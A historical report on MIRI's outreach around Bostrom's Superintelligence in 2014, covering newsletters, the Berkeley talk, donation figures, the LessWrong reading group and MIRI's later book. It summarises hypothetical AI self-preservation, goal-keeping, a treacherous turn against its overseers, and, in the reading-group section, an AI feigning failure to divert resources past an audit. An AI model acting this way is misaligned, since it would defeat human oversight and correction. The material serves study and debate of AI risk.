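# How MIRI used Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence in its outreach, July to December 2014

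## MIRI and the book before July 2014

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what could follow if people build machines far more intelligent than themselves. It came out in Britain in July. The United States release followed in September (Chen 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had worked on the same problem for more than a decade. A year before it helped to promote the book, MIRI had decided to spend less of its time on outreach, meaning work to inform or persuade people outside the organisation.

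### The institute in mid-2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the founders' stated purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI themselves. By 2013 the institute's mission had broadened to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a good effect on the world, whoever builds it. It ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, which MIRI still maintained in 2014.

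Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. The institute took its present name in January 2013. In March 2014 it announced several new researchers, including Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser a year later.

MIRI depended on donations, many of them from people in the technology business. The investor Peter Thiel agreed to match up to $250,000 in donations in the winter of 2013–14, and around January 2014 Jed McCaleb, the creator of the Ripple payment system, gave cryptocurrency worth $500,000. The institute's own audience was modest. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reported an average of 28,613 visitors a month to the new website and about 5,000 "likes" on Facebook.

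MIRI had long-standing ties to Bostrom. He was a research adviser to MIRI, though never an employee, and he had co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), to which Yudkowsky contributed. Carl Shulman, a MIRI staff researcher, wrote two papers with Bostrom, one on what evolution implies about the difficulty of building AI and one on selecting embryos for intelligence. MIRI counted the embryo selection paper among its accomplishments for 2013.

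### The turn away from outreach

In April 2013, MIRI announced that it would put less effort into outreach and move its research towards mathematics, after three months of planning with advice from more than twenty outsiders (MIRI, 2013). It had already handed the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and its training in rational thinking to a new group, the Center for Applied Rationality.

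Muehlhauser gave two reasons for cutting outreach. First, he was not sure that more of it would achieve much. Second, FHI was doing more outreach and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was starting to do the same, and both had the prestige of an old university, which MIRI could not match.

More than a year before Bostrom's book was published, MIRI was already treating it as a substitute for some of its own writing. MIRI had written many short explanations of why advanced AI might be dangerous, and it sent them to dozens of people a month. Muehlhauser now doubted that more explanations of the kind MIRI could easily pay for would be worth much, given what already existed, a forthcoming survey article by two other researchers, and Bostrom's book.

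MIRI instead chose Friendly AI research, now usually called alignment research. Its *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) describes this as sharpening philosophical problems into mathematical ones and then turning those into engineering problems. One example is the "Löbian obstacle". A system that acts only on what it can formally prove has difficulty proving that a successor using the same rules of proof is trustworthy, and an AI that rewrites itself would need a way around this.

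MIRI also expected mathematics to win academic attention more easily than forecasting or strategy. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk, whereas a reader of a paper on AI strategy has to accept several contested assumptions before the argument can begin. As evidence, Muehlhauser reported that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog, though a comment on a draft doesn't amount to an academic following. The research was at least cheap to try, since Muehlhauser expected further small workshops to cost about $5,000 each.

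By June 2014 he thought the bet had paid off. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) he proposed to go on reducing outreach and to leave most of it to others:

- FHI and CSER;
- the new Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and others had started in the Boston area that spring;
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook;
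- individual writers such as James Barrat, author of a popular book on AI risk.

MIRI's goals for the next six to twelve months were to produce more Friendly AI research, recruit more people to do it, and raise the money to pay them.

Muehlhauser justified this division of labour partly by pointing to other people's publicity. FHI, CSER and FLI had drawn attention to the subject, and Russell had been talking to colleagues at AI conferences. Muehlhauser had heard that, as a result, AI researchers were starting to accept that the problem looked important and to ask what they and their students could do about it. They wanted a technical agenda, and MIRI was writing one. If that was right, attention was no longer scarce, but interested researchers still lacked an answer to their question. The evidence was second-hand, however, and Muehlhauser did not say which researchers had asked or how many.

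MIRI set a "stretch" fundraising goal of $1.7 million for 2014. It had made a start on 6 May with SV Gives, a one-day online drive for Silicon Valley charities, which brought in about $110,000 in donations and $61,000 in matching funds and prizes. The total was about a tenth of the goal, and the summer and winter appeals were still to come.

Muehlhauser did not mention *Superintelligence* in the plan, although publication was only weeks away. For recruiting, he meant to use a collected edition of Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays, because the people who had contributed most to the research had usually read them. The other recruiting ideas were just as specialised: tutorials in several cities, possible cash prizes for solving set problems, and advertisements in journals for mathematicians and computer scientists.

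### The argument of the book

Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* (2014) with a comparison to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves because humans are somewhat more intelligent. He argues that if machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, our fate would depend on them in the same way. He uses the word superintelligence for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field.

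Bostrom considers several routes to superintelligence. Programmers might write an artificial intelligence, or engineers might scan a human brain in fine detail and run a copy of it on a computer, which he calls whole brain emulation. People might also raise human intelligence by genetic selection, connect brains to computers, or organise themselves into more capable networks. He thinks AI is ultimately the most likely route, because software is easy to copy and edit and can run on ever larger and faster hardware.

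In the expert surveys that Bostrom combined, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He warned that the samples were small and thought the respondents had underestimated the chance that it would arrive late. His argument concerns what happens after a breakthrough, so it does not depend on one being near.

What happens afterwards depends a good deal on speed. Bostrom's model of the "takeoff", the passage from human-level to far greater intelligence, is a simple ratio:

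rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers supply the effort. Past a point called the "crossover", the system itself supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, it cancels out the added effort and intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom takes a fast or moderate takeoff seriously, though he does not rule out a slow one. He argues that in a fast or moderate takeoff, a single project might get so far ahead of its rivals that it could impose its goals on the whole world.

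This is probably the most disputed step. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely admiring review, Brundage (2015) judged that Bostrom had not settled it and collected three objections. The economist Robin Hanson holds that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outpace all the others. Katja Grace, a researcher who had discussed the book with Bostrom, found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology reliably speeds it up, which weakens the link between effort and progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested that problems may grow in complexity so steeply that machines reach a limit, which human intelligence may face too. In the ratio, this would mean that recalcitrance may rise. We can use the model to work out what follows from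 either assumption, but not to determine which is true.

Bostrom then asks what a superintelligence would do. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind. By intelligence he means skill at reaching goals, not judgment about which goals are worth having. Brundage illustrates this with a person as clever as Einstein who wants only to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person would be very strange, but the idea is not contradictory.

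The next thesis concerns convergent instrumental goals, which are subgoals that help with almost any final goal. Suppose engineers build a superintelligent program and give it one aim, to compute as many digits of pi as possible. The aim sounds harmless, and it has nothing to do with people. Bostrom lists five subgoals, and each of them would serve it:

- Self-preservation. A program that someone has switched off computes no more digits.
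- Keeping its present goal. If the engineers changed the goal to something else, fewer digits of pi would result.
- Cognitive enhancement. A cleverer program would find faster methods.
- Better technology. Improved chips and power plants mean more computation.
- Resources. More matter and energy mean more computers.

The last item is the dangerous one. Pi has no final digit, so the program would never have enough computers, and the materials for building more include those people need to live. A program with the power to pursue a goal that left out human welfare would be dangerous even if it had no hostility towards anyone.

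Bostrom qualifies this thesis. An agent can sometimes gain by altering its own final goals, for instance to make a promise that others will believe. Acquiring resources without limit makes most sense for an agent that has no serious rivals and can expand easily, and much less for one competing with equals. The thesis also can't be used to predict particular actions, since a superintelligence might find plans that no human would think of.

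Bostrom argues from these steps that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, and that someone must therefore solve what he calls the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence would do. Testing the system while it is still weak may not help. In one of his examples, an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor works out that the surest way is to alter the sponsor's brain. If the AI is not yet strong enough to resist being stopped, it might hide this idea until it is, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

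Bostrom sorts the possible remedies into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by keeping it in a sealed environment or by setting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection tries to give the system goals that would be safe even if it escaped such limits. Brundage thought that Bostrom was better at showing why the obvious remedies fail than at supplying ones engineers could soon use, and that he gave little practical advice for governments and companies. Bostrom himself writes in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong, but that ignoring the subject would be a worse mistake.

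### MIRI's part in the book

Much of this argument was familiar to readers of MIRI's publications, and Bostrom acknowledged the connection. He thanked some sixty people for discussions that had clarified his thinking, including Yudkowsky, Shulman, the MIRI researchers Anna Salamon and Benja Fallenstein, and Elon Musk, whose public remarks later brought the book a great deal of attention. He thanked eleven people, including Muehlhauser and Shulman, for especially detailed comments. Malo Bourgon, also of MIRI, helped prepare the manuscript.

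*Superintelligence* cites nine works by Yudkowsky, five of them published by MIRI, and two MIRI reports by Shulman. It also devotes several pages to "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. For the convergent instrumental goals, Bostrom drew on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher outside MIRI, although Omohundro had presented one of the cited papers at MIRI's 2007 Summit.

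Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, went further, describing the book as based at least in part on MIRI's research and ideas and counting it among MIRI's outreach successes. Timelines credits MIRI with a substantial contribution to the book's publication, based on a 2015 comment by Shulman. Alexander was defending MIRI against a critic, and Shulman had been on its payroll, so neither was impartial. The book's acknowledgements and references are better evidence. They show that MIRI supplied some of the book's ideas and read drafts closely, but its people were a small minority of those Bostrom thanked, and he wrote the book as the head of another institute that had long studied the same questions.

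MIRI had also made one public commitment about the book before it appeared. In its December 2013 appeal to donors, MIRI (2013) listed its plans for further money, starting with hiring researchers, holding workshops and describing open mathematical problems, and ending with work on strategy. The strategy work planned for the coming months included interviews, a short introductory e-book and "a reader's guide" to Bostrom's forthcoming book. MIRI had helped promote another author's book before, as the same appeal listed a San Francisco launch party for Barrat's book among the year's accomplishments. The e-book, *Smarter Than Us* by Stuart Armstrong, came out in February 2014. The guide had to wait for Bostrom's text, and it grew into the online reading group that began on LessWrong in September.

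## The Berkeley talk and the appeals to donors, July to December 2014

MIRI had planned in June 2014 to leave most outreach to others, and its promotion of *Superintelligence* that autumn was accordingly limited. Apart from the reading group, it put notices in its newsletter, hosted one lecture by Bostrom and mentioned the book in two fundraising appeals.

In a brief notice in *MIRI's August 2014 newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2014) told subscribers that Bostrom would speak at UC Berkeley on 12 September. He wrote that *Superintelligence* was out in Britain and on Kindle in the United States, and that the American hardback would follow on 1 September. He opened the newsletter with a request for donations but did not connect the request with the book. In another brief notice, in *MIRI's September Newsletter* (2014), he invited subscribers to join the reading group.

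### Bostrom's talk at Berkeley

The lecture took place on a Friday evening in an auditorium in Sutardja Dai Hall, on the university campus. MIRI's *Nick Bostrom to speak about Superintelligence at UC Berkeley* announced that the room held 150 people, first come, first served, that copies of the book would be on sale, and that Stuart Russell would introduce the speaker. Russell had written an endorsement for the book, and Muehlhauser had proposed leaving outreach to him and others. MIRI was discussing formal collaboration with Berkeley faculty that summer, so holding the event on campus may also have helped its research plans.

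MIRI later described the audience as "a packed house". In November, MIRI (2014) announced that a video and transcript were available from BookTV, the books service of the American public affairs broadcaster C-SPAN. The recording probably promoted the book more than the talk itself did, since anyone could watch it and the room held only 150 people.

Berkeley was the last stop on an American tour. The Future of Humanity Institute (2014) published the schedule and handled requests for interviews.

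| Date in September | Place | Host or venue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Washington, DC | Noblis |
| 4 | Boston area | FLI and Harvard Effective Altruism |
| 8 | Chicago | Chicago Council on Science and Technology |
| 9 | Seattle | Microsoft Research |
| 9 | Seattle | Town Hall Seattle (sold out) |
| 11 | Mountain View | Google headquarters |
| 12 | Berkeley | MIRI |

The Future of Life Institute held its event in a Harvard auditorium, according to its *Nick Bostrom* (2014). Bostrom then had four more engagements in Britain and Germany, ending in Oxford on 13 October. MIRI provided one of the seven American events. Without that event, Bostrom would still have spoken at Google and Microsoft, where he could reach people who were building AI.

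### What MIRI told its donors

MIRI held two matching challenges in the second half of 2014. The first ran from 21 July to 15 August and matched donations up to a total of $200,000. In the appeal, MIRI (2014) listed ten accomplishments since the previous winter and ten current activities that donations would help support. The book came ninth among the activities, in a single line: "We're helping Nick Bostrom promote his Superintelligence book in the U.S." It was listed between talks with Berkeley faculty and an inquiry into federal research grants. Most of the other items were about mathematical papers, workshops and recruiting researchers.

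The second challenge ran from 1 December to 10 January, with a cap of $100,000. Two of the ten items in MIRI's list of accomplishments concerned the book. One was "12 weeks of discussion in our ongoing Superintelligence reading group", and the other was the Berkeley talk, with a remark on how full the room had been.

A donor who skimmed either appeal could have missed the book. MIRI did not include it in the winter list of things that donations would pay for, and did not use Bostrom's argument in either appeal to explain why people should give. It referred readers who did not know its mission to a separate page called "Why MIRI?".

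MIRI's next message to supporters did use Bostrom's vocabulary. In *January 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) welcomed a hundred-year Stanford programme on the social effects of AI, initially funded by the AI researcher Eric Horvitz. He wrote that two of the programme's 18 suggested research areas amounted to what Bostrom calls the superintelligence control problem, which he described as MIRI's own research focus.

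### The money raised in 2014

Both challenges reached their caps. The summer challenge brought in slightly more than $400,000, including $200,000 in matching funds from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall. MIRI counted 116 donors. The winter challenge brought in about $200,000 from 83 donors, and half of that was Peter Thiel's matching money. Thiel had also pledged $150,000 with no conditions.

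In his review of the year for MIRI, Muehlhauser put total contributions for 2014 at $1,237,557. The largest sources were:

- about $400,000 from the summer challenge;
- about $200,000 from the winter challenge;
- about $175,000 from SV Gives, the one-day drive in May;
- about $150,000 from Thiel's foundation, on top of his matching money;
- about $105,000 from Jed McCaleb.

The total was 73% of the $1.7 million stretch goal. Muehlhauser acknowledged that it fell far short, and explained that MIRI had decided soon after setting the goal to focus on recruiting instead of fundraising. He still thought this was the right choice.

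It is hard to find any effect of the book in these figures, because a capped challenge raises about the same total whether donors barely reach the cap or would have given twice as much. MIRI set a lower cap for the winter challenge, partly because of Thiel's terms and partly because it had already raised more than usual before December. So although the winter total was half the summer one, after far more publicity for the book, this doesn't mean that interest had fallen.

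The timing of the summer challenge also counts against a large effect. The three donors had promised their $200,000 by 21 July, only weeks after the British release. The challenge closed more than two weeks before the American hardback was due and four weeks before the Berkeley talk. Musk tweeted about the book while the challenge was open, and some donors may have seen his tweets. An effect is more likely to show in the winter challenge, but its largest donor, Thiel, was not new. His $250,000 in all was the same amount he had offered to match a year earlier, before the book was published.

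A comparison with 2013 doesn't settle the matter either. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had raised slightly less in 2014 than in 2013, and only because of one outlying gift. This was McCaleb's cryptocurrency donation, which MIRI's accounts place in 2013. Muehlhauser also wrote that fundraising had grown slightly if McCaleb's gifts in both years were excluded. These statements are hard to reconcile because McCaleb gave about $421,000 more in 2013 than in 2014. Either the total fell substantially or fundraising from other donors grew more than slightly.

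Even strong underlying growth in donations would not be clear evidence of the book's effect, because SV Gives had added about $175,000 in May, two months before publication. The same drive accounts for most of the year's growth in new donors, many of whom gave small sums. Apart from the five sources in Muehlhauser's list, everyone else gave only about $200,000 over the whole year, and the book came out halfway through the year. *Superintelligence* may well have prompted some gifts, but there is no sign of a surge in donations.

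In a passage about attracting researchers, Muehlhauser called the book "quite helpful for explaining why this field of research should exist". He did not credit it with bringing in money. He counted the Berkeley talk as part of an outreach effort that had declined over the year, as he had intended.

### The summer 2015 appeal

In 2014 MIRI had presented the book as one of its activities, but a year later it featured the book more prominently and used it to explain why its work mattered. In July 2015, MIRI (2015) opened its next summer appeal with *Superintelligence*, which it said had "raised awareness about the challenge that MIRI exists to address". The version for LessWrong, *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (2015), also began with the book's publication. Soares (2015), by then executive director, wrote a third version for the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good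 with one's money and time. He summarised the case for worrying about AI in three points and referred readers to Bostrom's book for the details.

This drive had no single goal and no matching. Large donors who would normally have offered matching money gave directly instead. MIRI described what it would do at five levels of funding, from $250,000, enough to add one to three researchers, to $6 million, enough to start a second research team with a different approach. The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, making it MIRI's largest up to then. It passed the first two targets, the second of which, $500,000, was meant to pay for a team of about ten core researchers.

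Because this total had no cap, it could rise with interest in a way that the 2014 totals could not. It was more than 50% higher than the previous summer's and came from more than twice as many donors. But MIRI had changed several things at once. The drive lasted six weeks instead of less than four, and the staff wrote 13 posts explaining MIRI's plans and reasoning. Some donors responded to the new design. One LessWrong reader, for example, gave $540 to help MIRI reach the target that would let it hire specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science.

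In *An Astounding Year* (2015), a post for MIRI's summer drive, Soares began with the book but placed the turning point at a conference FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015 for AI researchers and groups concerned with long-term risk. He had expected objections, but people there quickly agreed that there was a problem to work on. An open letter followed, and Musk gave $10 million for research grants. Anyone who gave to MIRI that summer could have been responding to the book, the conference, the letter or Musk's gift, and quite possibly to all of them.

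Donors who agreed with *Superintelligence* could still question whether MIRI was the right group to work on the problem. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact*, published during the drive, included comments from two of the institute's readers. Maxwell Fritz, a trader, accepted that AI was a real concern but had no idea whether MIRI was the right group to work on it. He noticed that MIRI's appeals tended to cite famous people who were worried about AI, and wanted to know which of them believed in MIRI. Tristan Tager, a graduate student in mathematics, asked what MIRI could do that Google, with its money and programmers, could not.

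The full-year accounts support a cautious reading. In *2015 in review*, Malo Bourgon (2016) reported contributions of $1,584,109, up 28%, and named the response to the book and the Puerto Rico conference as reasons interest in AI safety kept growing. However, he attributed the increase in contributions to particular new funders. An anonymous donor made a one-time gift of $219,000, FLI's grants came to $166,943, and at least $137,023 came through Raising for Effective Giving, a charity fundraising group, and a related foundation. Together these exceed the increase of about $347,000 because they also made up for losses elsewhere. Thiel stopped giving in 2015, and McCaleb's large gifts had ended. The number of new donors fell, though 2014 is a poor year for comparison because of SV Gives.

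The FLI grants are the money most likely to have come from the attention around the book, since Musk had paid for most of the grants programme. MIRI did not respond to the improvement by returning to public campaigning. Bourgon wrote in 2016 that MIRI had continued to give outreach a lower priority, although he still expected outreach to help find donors and researchers.

### MIRI's own book

MIRI reversed that approach about eight years later, announcing in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders had lost confidence that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and they had found the public and politicians more willing to listen than expected. By the end of the year, according to *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update* (2024), it was hiring more communications specialists and had a book of its own forthcoming.

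In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth, and that governments should act together to prevent it. This is a much more definite claim than Bostrom's that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. The book was the main recent focus of MIRI's communications team. MIRI (2025) reported that it had reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had drawn millions of views, and that members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. Reviews were often polarised. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

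In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) records that it raised $3,402,437, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new, but returning donors provided 62% of the individual donations. The fundraiser missed its target by the deadline even though MIRI's own staff had published a bestseller, backed by a full publicity campaign. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

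Some readers of the appeal doubted the new direction. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic quoted Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk* magazine, where she wrote that MIRI's core argument had not changed although AI technology had. The critic also thought that MIRI's staff took disagreement too badly to be good advocates. A MIRI employee, who elsewhere in the discussion called the book "a slam dunk", replied that the argument had never depended on a particular kind of AI.

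MIRI has since expanded its outreach. MIRI (2026) reported in March that its communications team had grown from five people to 13. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a news and analysis channel that MIRI launched in June. In September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's anniversary with a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies. In October, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Soares, now MIRI's president, thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

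## The LessWrong reading group, September to December 2014

Three days after Bostrom's Berkeley talk, MIRI opened an online reading group on *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, by then a MIRI research assistant, ran it on LessWrong and wrote a post every week until the end of March 2015.

In October 2013, almost a year before the LessWrong group began, a speaker in a discussion of MIRI's strategy mentioned starting a smaller reading group on Bostrom's nearly finished draft (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). The speaker expected technical work to attract the most able people and wanted them to think about strategy as well. The 2014 group was open to anyone.

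### How the group worked

MIRI (2014) announced the group on its blog on 31 August, in the week of the book's American release. Grace (2014) gave the details on LessWrong the same day, in *Superintelligence reading group*. A post would appear every Monday at 6pm Pacific time, starting on 15 September. Each would cover about half a chapter, following MIRI's preliminary reading guide. The group would meet in the comments under each post, and people could join in at any time.

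Grace welcomed newcomers and experts. People who had already read the book could use the group to review it, and those without time to read it could rely on her summaries. MIRI particularly encouraged AI researchers to take part, and suggested they use a pseudonym if they did not want their names publicly linked to their questions.

Grace told prospective members that she wanted to use the group to carefully assess the argument for doing something about AI. She also wanted material for a final reading guide to the book. MIRI had promised its donors this guide the previous December. The guide would draw mainly on her own notes, and she might add participants' contributions with their permission.

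News of the group spread a little beyond MIRI's own sites. On 4 September, Kurzweil Library, the news site of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, repeated the main details in a notice titled *Superintelligence reading group* (2014).

### The first weekly post

The opening post, Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group – Section 1* (2014), covered the book's first 18 pages, on the history of economic growth and of AI. Grace started with a summary in short points, most with page numbers. Economic growth has become much faster over history, in jumps that may correspond to the farming and industrial revolutions, so another jump is plausible and AI might cause it. Researchers had been predicting human-level AI since the 1940s, often too optimistically, but had rarely asked whether it would be dangerous. Computers had turned out good at some things people find hard, such as board games, and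 bad at things people find easy, such as recognising objects.

The notes that followed were much longer than the summary. In one, Grace explained why "human-level AI" is an unclear term. It could mean a machine that can do a person's work at any price, or one that can do it for what a person costs, and the two would have very different effects on society. It could also mean a machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill, in which case the first such machine would be far better than humans at many of them. If the term only means a machine that can replace most workers, farm machinery may have met that definition long ago.

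Another note explained maximum likelihood estimation, a statistical method that Bostrom mentions in connection with neural networks. The method finds the situation that would make your observations most probable, regardless of how common that situation is. Suppose someone writes to tell you that you have won a car. You would conclude from this method that you really have won, because someone would almost certainly tell you if you had. But spam is far more common than winning a car, so you probably haven't won.

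Grace also added material that was not in the book. She wrote that for the last few thousand years, the economy's growth rate seems to have risen roughly in proportion to its size. Anything that keeps growing this way becomes infinite at a finite date, and extending the trend from the thousand years up to 1950 gives a date in the late 20th century. Growth since 1950 has clearly not followed the trend.

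For readers who wanted to do their own research, she suggested three subjects: how investment in AI had changed over time, what progress in AI looked like in detail, and what economic models implied about human-level AI. These were large projects, and one participant later asked for at least one question that would take an afternoon instead of a PhD.

The post ended with the following week's reading: the rest of Bostrom's first chapter and *When Will AI Be Created?*, an essay by Muehlhauser, MIRI's director.

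### The discussion in week 1

Grace posted each of her own questions as a separate comment thread. About 40 of the 233 comments under *Superintelligence Reading Group – Section 1* are hers. The rest came from roughly 45 people, most using pseudonyms.

The highest-rated comment came from Muehlhauser, who said he liked the fable at the start of the book. In it, a flock of sparrows decides to find and raise an owl as a helper, and most of them set off to look for an egg before anyone has worked out how to tame an owl. A commenter, gallabytes, first praised the fable as a clear introduction to AI risk, then tested it on some acquaintances. Although they knew the book's title, most of them missed the point and thought the story was about the futility of trying to subdue nature. Gallabytes found this worrying for anyone who hoped to persuade the general public. This informal test was the only one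 of the book's effect on outsiders that came up in the thread.

John_Maxwell objected to the fable's advice, arguing that research without any owls was unlikely to yield much and that the best way to learn to control them would be to experiment on young ones and kill them before they grew too large. Muehlhauser replied that people study things that don't exist yet all the time. He gave the examples of scientists studying quantum computing without useful quantum computers and Alan Turing learning a lot about computers before any existed. The disagreement mattered to MIRI because its mathematical research depended on the assumption that people could make progress on controlling advanced AI before they had built it.

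When Grace asked what people had found least persuasive, RoboTeddy cited Bostrom's remark that the train of progress might not slow down at "Humanville Station", meaning that machines could quickly go from human-level to much greater intelligence. Bostrom gives little justification for this in the first chapter. RoboTeddy thought readers might conclude that Bostrom believed important things without much evidence, and suggested adding a reference to chapter 4, where Bostrom discusses the subject.

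NxGenSentience asked why engineers could not stop AI from advancing past human level, and suggested putting the first human-level systems on chips that could not be reprogrammed, with no radio or network connection and with batteries that people had to replace. Leplen answered that anyone who knew how to build such a machine would probably know enough to improve it, and that the machine might copy itself onto ordinary computers. Sebastian_Hagen added that economic and military competition would keep research going unless countries found a way to coordinate. Sebastian_Hagen's answer is probably stronger, because it would apply even if the technical precautions worked.

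Several people doubted the economic argument. One commenter, mvp9, thought it futile to predict the effects of AI by treating all of human history as a single data set. Grace replied that if we do not know how transformative AI will be, it helps to look at how often other technologies have made a big difference. Paul Christiano thought that historical growth, simple economic models and the prospect of automating automation together made explosive growth worth taking seriously. Mvp9 already agreed that explosive growth was likely, but found only the last of these reasons convincing.

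In answer to a question about how much more intelligent than a human a machine could be on the same energy, leplen compared their computing power, assuming that the brain performs about 100 trillion operations a second. At the Landauer limit, a theoretical minimum for the energy that computing takes, a machine could match that on 0.3 microwatts. On the brain's roughly 20 watts, it could perform some 65 million times as many operations. But leplen pointed out that this comparison measures only computing power, not intelligence.

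Grace also asked whether the reading had changed anyone's mind. Larks called it "perhaps slightly damning" that nobody had answered, though much of the chapter would have been familiar to LessWrong members, and then listed three small points that were new. PhilGoetz, who had a doctorate in AI, had learned nothing new but disagreed with little. At least in the first week, the group seems to have done more to attract people who already knew the subject than to change minds.

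### Topics and participation

The group reached its sixteenth topic by the end of 2014. LessWrong's *Reading Group*, an index of reading group posts, lists each post's comment count and score, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes.

| Monday | Topic | Comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Past developments and present capabilities | 233 | 43 |
| 22 September | Forecasting AI | 109 | 17 |
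| 29 September | AI and uploads (copies of human brains) | 139 | 17 |
| 6 October | Biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, organisations | 139 | 14 |
| 13 October | Forms of superintelligence | 114 | 22 |
| 20 October | Intelligence explosion kinetics (speed of takeoff) | 68 | 15 |
| 27 October | Decisive strategic advantage | 60 | 24 |
| 3 November | Cognitive superpowers | 96 | 14 |
| 10 November | Orthogonality of intelligence and goals | 80 | 14 |
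| 17 November | Instrumentally convergent goals | 33 | 13 |
| 24 November | The treacherous turn | 50 | 16 |
| 1 December | Malignant failure modes | 51 | 15 |
| 8 December | Capability control methods | 48 | 14 |
| 15 December | Motivation selection methods | 28 | 9 |
| 22 December | Oracles, genies and sovereigns | 30 | 11 |
| 29 December | Tool AIs | 38 | 12 |

The group continued for another 13 weeks in 2015, covering subjects such as worlds with many competing AIs, how to give a machine good values, and what people should do now.

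The 16 posts of 2014 have 1,316 comments, more than half of them on the first five posts. The average fell from about 147 comments a week in the first five weeks to about 40 in the last seven. Discussion shrank before the group reached the chapters on controlling a superintelligence, which were closest to MIRI's own research.

The number of readers may not have fallen as much as the number of comments. After the first week, the posts' scores stayed between 9 and 24 until the group ended, with no steady decline after December, so a core of people apparently kept reading and voting without commenting. The number of comments also depended on the subject. In February 2015 the post on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what an AI should aim at, drew 98 comments, the most since October.

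Comment counts are a rough measure. More than 20 of the comments in the first week were about quantum computers, which had little to do with the reading. Some were posted long afterwards, including one under the December post on tool AIs that cites research from 2019. The 6pm California start may also have put off some people in Europe, where it was the middle of the night, and one member asked for an earlier time. The figures don't show how many people bought or finished the book because of the group.

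In late December, The Browser's *Alan Bennett, Islamic State, Artificial Intelligence, Christmas In Auschwitz, Martin Brest*, a selection of recommended articles, included Grace's notes on oracles, genies and sovereigns alongside pieces from the *London Review of Books* and the *New York Review of Books*. In Bostrom's terms, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. The recommendation may have brought Grace many readers, but her post has only 30 comments, two more than the previous week's.

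### Objections to Bostrom and to MIRI

The last post of the year was about tool AI, meaning software that does a job, like a route planner, and has no goals of its own. Bostrom doubts that powerful enough software of this kind would be safe, because a strong search for solutions may start to work much like an agent pursuing a goal.

One participant commenting on *Superintelligence 16* (Grace, 2014), who admitted to not having read the book, complained that Bostrom's earlier work had set up a straw man. The participant argued that supporters of tool AI need a system that is too limited to do harm, not one without goals. For example, they could order it to solve a problem with a fixed amount of energy and then stop, which would leave it too little energy to work out how to deceive them.

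Another participant said the system could get around this by answering easy questions, pretending to fail at hard ones, and spending the energy it saved on its own plans. The critic proposed an audit in which the system would have to hand over parts of the record of its computation, without knowing in advance which parts. Faking them would take extra work that the auditors could detect. It was an open question whether people could still spot deception this way when the task was very complex. The critic thought that MIRI should be studying such questions and that its preconceptions about AI were getting in the way.

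Another commenter criticized MIRI's basic approach, accusing people who thought like MIRI of treating safety as all or nothing, to be settled by mathematical proof. The commenter said an engineer would instead combine several imperfect protections. Some readers on MIRI's own site thus wanted engineering, although MIRI had chosen mathematics partly because it expected academics to take it seriously.

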